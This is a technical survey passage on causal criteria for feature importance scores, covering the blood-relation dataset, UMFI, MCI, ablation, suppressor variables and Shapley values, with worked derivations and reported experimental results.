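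A middle position is to change the true feature and observe the model's output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes this position because the approach of Janzing and colleagues ignores causal relations between features in the real world. If smoking is a model's only input, editing a tobacco tax entry in the data does not change the output, but raising the actual tax would change it by changing who smokes.

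*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) makes the broadest claim for causality in this debate. Karimi thinks that explanation methods keep disagreeing because researchers have neglected the ground truth they should aim at, which is the causal model of the system being explained. The paper sorts requests for explanation into questions about the data, the model and individual decisions, and it allows the causal model to differ with the question. "Why are most successful applicants male?" calls for a causal model of the world, while a question about a network's internal workings calls for a causal model of the network, whose variables are its layers and outputs.

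Karimi offers one theorem that the true causal model is sufficient to answer six core questions about data, models and decisions, and another that it is necessary, because any other causal model will get at least one of the six wrong. Both theorems depend heavily on the paper's setup. The paper defines a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions, so necessity follows almost immediately.

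Karimi defends the theorems as an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics, and denies that they are tautologies. Even taken at face value, they do not show that every question needs the full causal model, and they do not cover whether effects or proxies should get zero credit. Karimi also concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* thus supports asking causal questions explicitly but does not argue for the ancestor criterion.

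### Diagnosis

Doctors usually diagnose diseases from their effects. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so that a doctor can decide whether to trust the prediction. All three features are symptoms rather than causes of flu, so the list would be empty under the ancestor criterion.

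Some more invented numbers show how much this can leave out. Smokers in the earlier example have a 20% risk of cancer. Suppose that 60% of people with cancer lose weight, compared with 5% of people without it. For a smoker who has lost weight, the probability of cancer is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 75\%.$$

An explanation that mentions only smoking accounts for the 20% but not for the jump to 75%, and that jump is the reason to order a scan.

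König's thesis distinguishes diagnosis, which needs only association, from treatment, which needs causes. Weight loss can help a doctor diagnose cancer, but feeding the patient to reverse it will not cure the disease. A doctor may need both kinds of information about the same patient, so an importance score needs to come with a statement of its intended purpose.

### Prediction and transfer to new settings

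A separate argument for favouring causes is that models built on them should keep working when conditions change. If the target's structural equation is the same in a new hospital or a new state, the relation between the target and its parents is the same too, whatever happens to the other variables. Nastl and Hardt set out the formal version. Among all predictors $f_\theta$, the one that follows the causal equation has the lowest worst-case error,

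$$\theta^{causal} = \arg\min_\theta \sup_{Q} E_Q[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))],$$

where $Q$ ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce, however extreme. The result assumes that the features include every parent of the target. It also concerns the worst case, so another predictor may do much better when the change is mild.

When conditions stay the same, leaving out the target's effects generally reduces accuracy. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* that, under faithfulness and some technical conditions, any set of features that allows the best possible prediction must contain the whole Markov blanket, including the target's effects and their other parents. More data cannot make up for a missing member of the blanket. Redundant columns are a milder problem. In linear regression with $n$ cases and $F$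 features, $k$ of them in the blanket, they add an error of about $\sigma^2(F-k)/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and this error shrinks as the data grow.

Dropping features can still help when data are limited. Wan and colleagues simulated 3,450 prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases each. Training on the true Markov blanket alone reduced the error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every feature, and by 2% for the lasso, which already discards many. But the blanket includes the target's effects as well as its causes, so these gains did not come from keeping causes alone.

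Nastl and Hardt tested how well models transfer between groups or places on 16 real tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they picked a conservative set of features that almost certainly influence the target, and a wider "arguably causal" set. For diabetes, the conservative set was education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They trained a range of models on each set and on all the features.

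In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the best accuracy in both the original domain and the new one, within statistical error. In seven tasks, they also lost less accuracy in the new domain than the models with conservative sets. The conservative set had the smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where its model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In the five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

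The conservative sets were sometimes tiny. To predict length of stay in intensive care, for example, Nastl and Hardt kept 5 of 7,491 features. The wider sets are a fairer test, and in 15 tasks their loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all features. This removes most of the penalty for using causes but shows no advantage. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that real tabular data rarely meet its assumptions, and that anyone who recommends causal features for transfer should produce datasets where those features help.

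In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined the three tasks with the largest gaps and found that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relation to the target. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Many non-causal features had a stable relation to the target. Either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or there were hidden common causes, and in both cases the theory's guarantee of stability would not apply.

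Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins. They generated data from

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a set of features they call non-causal, and $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 in testing. If all the features are independent and the noise and each feature have variance 1, a model with all features has an error of $1 + 4\lVert b \rVert^2$ after the change, against $1 + \lVert b \rVert^2$ for a model with $x$ alone. Without the change, the model with all features wins by $\lVert b \rVert^2$. But if we read the formula as a structural equation, $r$ is a cause of $y$ whose effect reverses. So the simulation shows that it pays to drop unstable features, which need not be the non-causal ones.

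Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of models that use all features to hidden common causes whose distribution differs between places. In one of their simulations, $y$ rises with $x$ in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope because the hidden variable shifts both $x$ and $y$. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments, even though the ancestor criterion would ignore that proxy.

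*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives accuracies in new environments for Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets. The last three methods in the table are designed to handle changes of environment.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
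| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The conservative causal set comes last in every row. The wider set does slightly better than the full feature set in three of the five rows, so dropping features that are clearly not causes does little harm here.

Some studies report more success. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained a model on patients aged 75 or younger, using only direct causes of the outcome, and found high accuracy on older patients. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it constructs new features, but doesn't exclude any variable outright. On US census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when applied to another state or a later year. The *CAFE* result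 supports using causal knowledge to guide model building, but not removing everything except causes.

How much causal features help in a new setting depends on the size and kind of change. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2024) finds that a benchmark can show the benefit of causal features only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst with plenty of data from the old setting and $n$ labelled cases from the new one. Causal knowledge suggests several candidate sets of features that may have kept their relation to the target. For linear models, the analyst can reliably exploit the best candidate only if its error in the new setting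 is lower than that of the others by at least roughly $\log(\text{number of candidates})/n$. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the change is large, because large changes create large differences between candidates.

The best model may use features that are not causes. In an example from Kostin and colleagues, a model has to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The difference changes how one symptom appears but may not affect another. If the second symptom is unaffected, a model that uses it along with the causes transfers as safely as one that uses only the causes, and could predict better.

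## The blood-relation dataset and how methods score on it

To find out which criterion an importance score follows, researchers can run it on simulated data, where they know the causal graph because they wrote the equations. Janssen and colleagues made a dataset of this kind to test their blood relation axiom, which credits causes of the target, its effects and features that share a cause with it, and nothing else. They adapted the graph from the gum-chewing example of Harel and colleagues and added one variable at each end:

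x1 → x2 → x3 ← S → y → x4

The target is y. S is hidden, so the features are x1, x2, x3 and x4. In the gum-chewing example, S would be smoking, y cancer, x3 gum chewing and x2 earache. The dataset adds x1, a cause of earache such as a head cold, and x4, an effect of cancer such as weight loss.

The equations are

$$x_1 \sim N(0,1), \qquad S \sim N(0,1)$$

$$x_2 = 3x_1 + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim U(-1,1)$$

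$$x_3 = x_2 + S$$

$$y = S + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim U(-0.5,0.5)$$

$$x_4 = y + \gamma, \qquad \gamma \sim Exp(1).$$

Here N(0,1) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, U is a uniform distribution over the range in brackets, and Exp(1) is an exponential distribution with mean 1.

Under the axiom, x3 should get a positive score because it shares the cause S with the target y, and x4 should get one because it is an effect of y. The other two features should get zero because their only path to y runs through x3, a collider, so they are independent of y.

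Janssen and colleagues generated 1,000 observations, scored the four features using random forests of 100 trees, and repeated this 100 times. They measured predictive performance by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, and predicted each observation using only trees that had not trained on it. They then expressed each feature's score as a percentage of the total for all four.

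### How the unrelated features got credit

Marginal contribution importance (MCI) assigned more than half of the total importance to x1 and x2, the two features that should have had none. Ablation, permutation importance and conditional permutation importance all assigned a significant share to x2. Only ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI), the method Janssen and colleagues proposed, assigned about zero to both features. It assigned most of the importance to x4 and the rest to x3.

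A linear calculation explains most of this pattern. Suppose the data are unlimited and the worth of a set of features is the share of y's variance that the best linear formula explains. Alone, x2 explains nothing. Alone, x3 explains

$$\frac{Cov(x_3,y)^2}{Var(x_3)\,Var(y)} = \frac{1}{\frac{31}{3} \times \frac{13}{12}} \approx 0.09.$$

The figure is low because S contributes only about a tenth of the variance of x3, and x2 contributes the rest. But x3 − x2 = S, so the two columns together recover the hidden cause exactly. They explain 12/13 of the variance of y, or about 0.92, and the rest is the noise ε. Adding x2 to x3 therefore gains 0.83, although x2 has no connection to the target. Adding x1 to x3 gains only 0.60, for a total of 0.69, because x3 − 3x1 equals S plus the noise δ.

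The same calculation gives every score that compares sets of features:

| Score (linear calculation) | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Shapley | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| MCI | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| UMFI | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

MCI takes the largest gain, so it selects exactly the combinations that recover S. In the linear calculation, x1 and x2 get half of the total, close to what the forests produced.

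Ablation assigns x1 no importance because x1 does not improve prediction once x2 is in the data. It assigns x2 less importance than MCI does because a model without x2 can still subtract 3x1 from x3. It assigns x4 almost no importance, even though x4 has the strongest association with the target, because x2 and x3 already supply nearly everything x4 could add.

For permutation importance, it helps to look at the best linear model:

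$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{12}{13}(x_3 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{13}(x_4 - 1).$$

The coefficients of x2 and x3 are equal in size, so shuffling either column makes the predictions much worse. Conditional shuffling greatly lowers the score of x2, but not to zero, because x2 still adds information when all the other features are known.

MCI would still credit x1 and x2 if we had more data. A feature's MCI score must be at least as large as its ablation score on the full feature set or any subset of it. The ablation score of x2 is positive in the full data, and that of x1 is 0.60 if we remove x2 and x4. Janssen and colleagues point out that the ablation requirement also contradicts their axiom in the gum-chewing example, so they left it out of their own list.

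They also reran the test with extremely randomized trees, which resemble random forests but choose the split points in each tree at random. UMFI again gave x1 and x2 scores near zero, though much of its credit moved from x4 to x3. MCI still credited x2, but its score for x1 fell almost to zero. Janssen and colleagues call this low score correct, which it is by their axiom, but it is an error by MCI's own definition, since that refers to the best possible predictor and even a linear formula gains 0.60 from x1. Most likely, the trees failed to learn the subtraction from 1,000 cases, which would mean that a method can look better on this dataset because its model is worse.

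### How UMFI works

UMFI compares two models for each feature, after altering the other features so that they no longer carry any information about the one it is scoring. In symbols,

$$U(x_i) = \nu(\tilde{F}_i \cup \{x_i\}) - \nu(\tilde{F}_i),$$

where $\tilde{F}_i$ stands for the altered features and $\nu$ for predictive worth. The simplest way to alter them is to regress each one on $x_i$ and keep only the residual, the part that the regression does not explain.

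To score x2 in the blood-relation dataset, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Regress x3 on x2. The slope is 1, so the residual is x3 − x2, which is S.
2. Regress x4 on x2. The slope is 0, so x4 stays as it was.
3. Regress x1 on x2. The residual is a mixture of x1 and δ, neither of which has anything to do with y.
4. Predict y from the three residuals. In the linear calculation, they explain 0.93 of its variance.
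5. Add x2 and predict again. The share is still 0.93, so x2 scores zero.

Ablation gives x2 a positive score because x2 helps remove noise from x3. UMFI removes that noise before measuring importance, so adding x2 explains no more of the variance. When UMFI scores x3, the altered features explain 0.84 of the variance and adding x3 brings this back to 0.93, so x3 scores 0.09. For x4, the figures are 0.41 and 0.93.

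The UMFI scores in the table are identical to the bivariate ones because the gain from adding a feature back always equals its squared correlation with the target when regression removes the dependence and linear R² measures the worth. An ordinary correlation coefficient would therefore have passed the test on this dataset as well as UMFI did. Janssen and colleagues did not include a bivariate score in the comparison.

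A correlation avoids collider effects too, as Martin and Haufe note, but unlike UMFI it misses interactions. Another simulation by Janssen and colleagues has four independent features and the target

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + sign(x_1 x_2) + x_3 + x_4.$$

Neither x1 nor x2 alone predicts the sign term. When the features are independent, UMFI has no dependence to remove, so it gives the same scores as ablation and credits x1 and x2 for their interaction. All the methods that Janssen and colleagues tried handled this interaction correctly.

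In a harder version, x1 was correlated with x2, and x3 with x4. MCI then rated all four features about equally, because the sets that give x1 its largest gain exclude x2 and therefore miss the interaction. UMFI, ablation and both permutation scores still rated x1 and x2 above x3 and x4. But when x3 was a near-copy of x1, ablation and conditional permutation importance gave both features almost no importance, although x1 was one of two equal causes of the target. UMFI was the only method that did reasonably well in all of these simulations.

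### The theorem and its assumptions

Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI satisfies three axioms. Removing other features never raises a score. Adding a column that an analyst could compute from the existing ones changes no other score, and exact duplicates score the same. The third is the blood relation axiom. The proof assumes that

- the features and the target have a joint Gaussian distribution;
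- $\nu$ increases linearly with the mutual information between the features and the target;
- the analyst uses linear regression to remove the dependence;
- the data are faithful to the causal graph (for the blood relation axiom only).

The argument for the blood relation axiom is short. Under these assumptions, the score is proportional to the information that $x_i$ adds about the target given the altered features:

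$$U(x_i) \propto I(Y; X_i \mid \tilde{F}_i).$$

If the score is zero, $X_i$ is independent of $Y$ given $\tilde{F}_i$. The regression also makes $X_i$ independent of $\tilde{F}_i$, so $X_i$ is independent of $Y$. For Gaussian data the converse also holds, so the score is zero exactly when the feature and the target are independent. Under faithfulness, this independence means that they are not blood-related.

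The blood-relation dataset is not Gaussian, since it contains uniform and exponential noise. UMFI's scores for x1 and x2 are still exactly zero in theory, because the links between the features are linear and subtraction leaves S intact.

Without Gaussian data, UMFI is still guaranteed to give every blood-related feature a positive score if the data are faithful and the dependence is gone, but it can also give an unrelated feature a positive score. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease and a test always detects it, but a clerk swaps "positive" and "negative" on a random 10% of reports. The features are the report and a note of whether the clerk swapped it. The swap is unrelated to the disease. It is also independent of the report, because half of the reports are positive whether or not the clerk swapped them, so UMFI has no dependence to remove. Adding the swap column raises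 accuracy from 90% to 100%, so UMFI gives it a positive score.

The example violates faithfulness because swapping affects the report yet is independent of it. Janssen and colleagues prove the axiom for non-Gaussian data in two further cases. One requires a faithful causal graph for the scored feature, the altered features and the target together, which the clinic's data lack. The other requires that features provide no extra information in combination, which rules out the interactions for which an analyst would prefer UMFI to a correlation.

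All of these results rely on removing dependence successfully, and small failures can matter. Suppose the only features are x2 and x3, and the regression removes only 90% of x2 from x3. The altered x3 is then S + 0.1x2, which explains 0.84 of the variance of y. Adding x2 raises this to 0.92, so x2 scores 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.09 that x3 should score.

### Tests on genes and rivers

For a test on real measurements, Janssen and colleagues used gene activity to predict which of four types of breast cancer each of 571 patients had. From more than 17,000 genes, they took 50 that earlier studies had used: ten known to be associated with breast cancer and 40 chosen at random. They shuffled the values of each randomly chosen gene across patients to make sure it had no link to the disease.

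Each method ran 200 times, each time on 500 of the patients. A method was right about an associated gene if the gene's median score was above zero, and right about a shuffled gene if the median was exactly zero. One version of UMFI used linear regression to remove the other genes' dependence on the scored gene. Another used optimal transport, which can also remove non-linear dependence. Roughly, optimal transport groups patients by their value of the scored gene and adjusts the other genes' values until their distributions match across groups.

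| | MCI (approximate) | UMFI, linear regression | UMFI, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated genes credited | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled genes at zero | 0% | 97.5% | 77.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 20% | 98% | 82% |
| Spread of scores between runs | 6.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Features scored in one hour | 130 | about 4,000 | about 3,000 |

The spread is the average interquartile range of the scores divided by their average median, so UMFI's scores varied much more from run to run. But UMFI takes less computation. It needs two models per feature, while exact MCI needs one for every possible set of features and processed only 19 features in an hour. The version of MCI in the table saves time by considering only small sets. After 5,000 runs, which took less than ten hours, both versions of UMFI sorted all 50 genes correctly.

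Ablation gave importance to eight of the ten associated genes and none of the 40 shuffled ones. Its accuracy by the same count was 96%, higher than that of UMFI with optimal transport, although Janssen and colleagues found ablation's scores too noisy to interpret. Permutation importance gave zero to 29 of the shuffled genes. Conditional permutation importance gave importance to all ten associated genes but ranked some shuffled genes above one of them, CDK6.

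Unlike the simulation, the gene test measures how often a method scores noise as signal. A shuffled gene is independent of every other column, so it cannot make another feature more informative, as x2 does in the simulation. With unlimited data, ablation and MCI would also give it zero. With limited data, MCI is especially prone to scoring noise as signal because it takes the largest of many noisy estimates, which is nearly always above zero.

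UMFI scored better in the table with linear regression than with optimal transport, even though linear regression failed to remove the dependence between the original, unshuffled genes. Optimal transport removed it so well that a random forest could no longer predict any gene from the altered versions of the others. One likely reason for the difference in scores is that a shuffled gene has no dependence to remove. Janssen and colleagues applied the regression only when its slope was statistically significant, so it left most columns unchanged, but optimal transport distorted them anyway.

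Janssen and colleagues also scored the 50 genes without shuffling. MCI gave all of them nonzero scores, while UMFI gave zero to 14 with linear regression and to 10 with optimal transport. They count this in favour of UMFI, because they think it unlikely that all 40 random genes carry information about breast cancer. But nobody knows how many do, and the random forests classified 79% of patients correctly with the original genes and 76% with the shuffled ones, which suggests that some of the random genes are informative.

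Dependence between features is harder to remove in the hydrology data, which describe 643 river catchments in the United States by 29 features of climate, soil, geology, terrain and land cover. The target is average yearly streamflow. A model could predict each feature from the others with an R² of at least 0.65, and neither linear regression nor optimal transport removed all of this dependence.

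UMFI nevertheless ranked average rainfall and aridity highest and soil and geology among the lowest, in line with earlier research. This agreement is reassuring about the top of the ranking, but the axiom concerns which features get zero, and we can't tell whether UMFI gave zero to the right ones because the true causal graph is unknown.

### What the dataset can say about ancestry

None of the four features in the blood-relation dataset is a causal ancestor of y, whose only ancestor in the graph is the hidden variable S. The ancestor criterion therefore requires all four to receive zero importance. UMFI violates it by giving the most importance to x4, an effect of y. If x4 is weight loss and y is cancer, a researcher who treated the ranking as a list of causes would put weight loss first.

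UMFI is designed to credit effects, so this is not a defect in it, but it does limit what anyone can conclude from the test. The dataset can rule out methods that credit x3 or x4, since they fail the ancestor criterion, but it can't confirm that a method detects causes, because one that gives every feature zero importance would get a perfect score.

The features that deserve credit depend on the criterion:

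| Criterion | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model use (best linear model) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Blanket | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Association or blood relation | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ancestor | no | no | no | no |
| Parent | no | no | no | no |

In the linear calculation, ablation gives positive scores to x2, x3 and x4, which are exactly the features in the Markov blanket. It therefore correctly identifies the features that add information when all the others are known, and fails only as a measure of association.

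In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define five kinds of irrelevance, which roughly match the model-use, association and ancestor criteria and two versions of the blanket criterion. They argue that, in general, researchers should judge a method by the kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect, and should not compare methods with different aims as if they were competitors. By that standard, the comparison on the blood-relation dataset is fair to UMFI and any other score meant to reflect association, but unfair to ablation and conditional permutation importance if analysts use them to choose a model's inputs.

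Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish a method's aim from what a score of zero proves. In their example, X1 causes X2, X2 causes X3 and X3 causes the target. Once X3 is known, X1 adds nothing, so its ablation score is zero. Its Shapley value is positive because X1 helps when X3 is missing from the feature set. X1 is an ancestor of the target, so the Shapley value happens to agree with the ancestor criterion here. In the blood-relation dataset, however, Shapley averaging gives a score of 0.07 to x1, which is unrelated to the target.

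### Turning it into a test of ancestry

Recording S as a fifth feature would make the dataset more useful. The ancestor criterion would then require a positive score for S and zero for the rest, while the blood relation axiom would require positive scores for S, x3 and x4. A method could no longer pass by crediting nothing. The linear calculation predicts these results:

| Score (linear calculation) | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | S |
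|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| MCI | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| UMFI | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

All three methods fail the ancestor criterion. UMFI comes closest because it ranks the only cause first, but it also assigns some importance to the effect and the proxy, x3. MCI ranks x3 and the cause equally. Ablation gives the cause a score of zero and the effect a small positive score.

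Ablation's result is partly an artefact of the equations. The equation x3 = x2 + S has no noise, so an analyst can still compute S from x2 and x3 after the S column is deleted. This breaks faithfulness, because S is y's parent but adds no information about y once x2 and x3 are known. If x3 had its own noise with variance 1, the ablation score of S would be 0.27. A version of the dataset for testing ancestry should therefore record S and add noise to x3. It should also include a cause of S, because a graph in which y's only ancestor is its parent cannot separate the ancestor criterion from the parent criterion.

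### Later use of the dataset

The dataset seems to have had little use since. The clearest case is in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), which calls it the "UMFI blood relation dataset". The paper proposes PIDF, a method that computes three numbers for each feature: the information it shares with the target, the extra information it provides in combination with other features, and how much of the total is redundant.

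Their main text describes the test as checking whether features relate to the target "via a directed path or causal ancestor". This wording is easy to mistake for the ancestor criterion. Read literally, it would also exclude x3, which has no directed path to or from y and so is not its ancestor. An appendix instead refers to "blood relationships", which matches the original axiom. They probably meant to write "common ancestor" instead of "causal ancestor".

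The equations in Westphal and colleagues' paper also differ from the original. They build x3 from x1 instead of x2, so the graph becomes x2 ← x1 → x3 ← S. The features that should get credit under the axiom are still x3 and x4. But now x3 − x1 = S, so ablation would mistakenly credit x1 instead of x2. If the experiments used the printed equations, their scores are not comparable with those of Janssen and colleagues.

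Westphal and colleagues report that PIDF, unlike MCI, does not credit the unrelated features. This is hard to reconcile with its definition. PIDF adds the information that a feature shares with the target to the largest extra amount that it provides with any set of other features:

$$I(Y;F_i) + \max_{P}\,[\,I(Y;F_i,P) - I(Y;P) - I(Y;F_i)\,] = \max_{P}\,[\,I(Y;F_i,P) - I(Y;P)\,].$$

The right-hand side is MCI with mutual information as the measure of worth, so an exact calculation would credit x1 and x2 just as MCI does, whichever version of the equations one uses. The reported scores come from neural-network estimates of information and a shortcut that avoids searching every set, and either may account for the difference.

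In a separate test of feature selection, Westphal and colleagues count only one of the four features as a correct selection. PIDF selects only that feature, while permutation importance selects all four. Under the blood relation axiom, two features would receive importance, and the best prediction needs three. In the original dataset, x2, x3 and x4 together explain 93% of the variance of y in the linear calculation, while no single feature explains more than 52%.

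Westphal and colleagues also reuse the breast cancer genes and again change the description. They write that the ten genes are known to cause cancer, whereas Janssen and colleagues described them as "known to be associated with breast cancer". Neither paper tests whether the activity of these genes causes the disease, results from it or is a proxy, so a high score for them is evidence that a method detects association, but not that it detects causes.

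## Why methods credit features unrelated to the target

Most scores gave credit to x2 in the blood-relation dataset, although it has no connection to the target. This can happen whenever an unrelated feature shares noise with an informative one. A model predicts better if it subtracts the shared noise, which requires giving weight to the unrelated feature. An unrelated feature used this way is called a suppressor. Sex was the suppressor in the earlier example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women.

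If faithfulness holds, suppressors occur only in data that contain effects or proxies of the target. An unrelated feature can become informative only when the model also includes a collider between that feature and the target, or a descendant of the collider. Neither can be a cause of the target, because the unrelated feature would then be associated with the target through it. A dataset with only causal ancestors and irrelevant columns therefore has no suppressors, but few analysts know enough to assemble one.

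### Deriving the weights

In what Haufe and colleagues call Example A, the target $Y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2.$$

The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. $X_2$ is pure noise, but it carries information about the noise in $X_1$. Given $X_2$, the expected value of $H_1$ is $(c s_1/s_2)X_2$, so the best model subtracts that amount from $X_1$.

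The standard formula for the best classifier gives the same answer. For two normal classes with the same noise covariance $\Sigma$, the weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. The means differ only in $X_1$, so the weights are proportional to the first column of $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is itself proportional to $(s_2^2, -c s_1 s_2)$. Scaled to length 1, they are

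$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio $c s_1/s_2$ is 1.01. The informative feature gets a weight of 0.70 and the unrelated one gets −0.71. Subtracting the unrelated feature cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy from 87% to 97%. A model with $X_2$ alone performs at chance.

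Haufe and colleagues point out that the weight of an unrelated feature can be arbitrarily high. In this example, the extreme cases come from the choice of units. If the analyst first rescales both features to the same spread, the weight of $X_2$ relative to that of $X_1$ is $|c|s_1/\sqrt{1+s_1^2}$, which is always below 1. For the numbers above it is 0.53, so rescaling reduces the problem but does not remove it.

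### An output independent of a heavily weighted input

Example B is the earlier case $X_1 = Y - X_2$, in which $X_2$ is independent of $Y$ and the best model is $f = X_1 + X_2 = Y$. Both features have a weight of 1, yet the output is independent of $X_2$. The covariance of the two shows how this comes about:

$$Cov(f, X_2) = -Var(X_2) + Var(X_2) = 0.$$

The output in Example A is independent of $X_2$ too, because the model subtracts exactly the part of the noise that $X_2$ can predict.

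Editing the suppressor $X_2$ alone still changes the output, so methods that edit inputs separately give it credit. Some methods that average over real cases give it zero credit because it is independent of the target.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many common scores in Example A. For the variances and correlation above, these formulas give the following global scores.

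| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Slope of partial dependence plot | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Deletion without refitting (squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the model output | 0.91 | 0 |

All the nonzero scores for $X_2$ would vanish if the noise in the two features were uncorrelated, because the model would then ignore $X_2$.

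**Gradients and related methods.** A gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in one input. In a linear model it equals the weight, so it credits any suppressor with a nonzero weight. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a linear model this gives $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, which is zero for such a suppressor only if its value equals the baseline value.

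Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output of a neural network and passes shares of it back, layer by layer, to the inputs. According to Haufe and colleagues, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and others showed that this method also reduces to the weights when the model is linear. A generalisation called deep Taylor decomposition measures each contribution from a reference point. If that point is an estimate of the noise in the input, only the signal is left and the suppressor gets zero relevance. Kindermans and colleagues built PatternNet and PatternAttribution on this idea. Both methods need training data to estimate the noise, and a different reference point can produce a very different explanation.

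When the original model is linear and LIME perturbs the features independently, its fitted coefficients are roughly proportional to the original weights. LIME never uses the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the real data, so its coefficients don't show that one feature is in the model to correct the other.

When $X_2$ is shuffled, the noise it used to cancel stays in the prediction, and the shuffled values add an equal amount of new noise. Deleting $X_2$ leaves the original noise but adds none, so the deletion score is half the permutation score.

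The deletion result also undermines a common test of explanation methods, which removes the features a method ranks highest and checks whether the model gets worse. Wilming and colleagues note that such "faithfulness" tests behave like importance scores themselves. Deleting $X_2$ makes the model worse, so a method that credits $X_2$ can pass the test.

**Partial dependence.** A partial dependence plot shows the average output when the analyst sets one feature to a given value in every case and leaves the others unchanged. For $X_2$, the plot is a line with slope −0.71. An M-plot instead averages the output over only the cases that actually have that value. When $X_2 = 1$, $X_1$ is on average 1.01 higher than usual, which offsets the negative weight of $X_2$, so the M-plot is flat.

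For a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 0$, the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (0.51, 0.50). The counterfactual explanation would be to lower $X_1$ by 0.49 and raise $X_2$ by 0.50. Both changes help to reverse the decision, but neither would affect the target.

### When Shapley values avoid the problem

When $X_1 = 0$ and $X_2 = 1$, either value alone leaves both classes equally likely, but together they make $Y = -1$ more than 99.9% certain, because $X_2 = 1$ implies that the noise in $X_1$ is close to 1. The model output is −0.71. Marginal Shapley values assign all of it to $X_2$, the suppressor. Conditional Shapley values assign −0.36 to each feature, because $X_2$ contributes nothing when added first and the whole output when added second.

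Martin and Haufe show how easily people could misread such a score. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 129 leaves the probability of diabetes at 15% if nobody knows what the patient ate. It rises to 91% after a light breakfast of $C = 35$ and falls to 0.3% after a heavy one of $C = 85$, because the food then explains the high reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are therefore negative when intake is high, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

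One version of Shapley values does give the suppressor zero in Example A. Wilming and colleagues define the worth of a set of features as

$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} w_j r_j,$$

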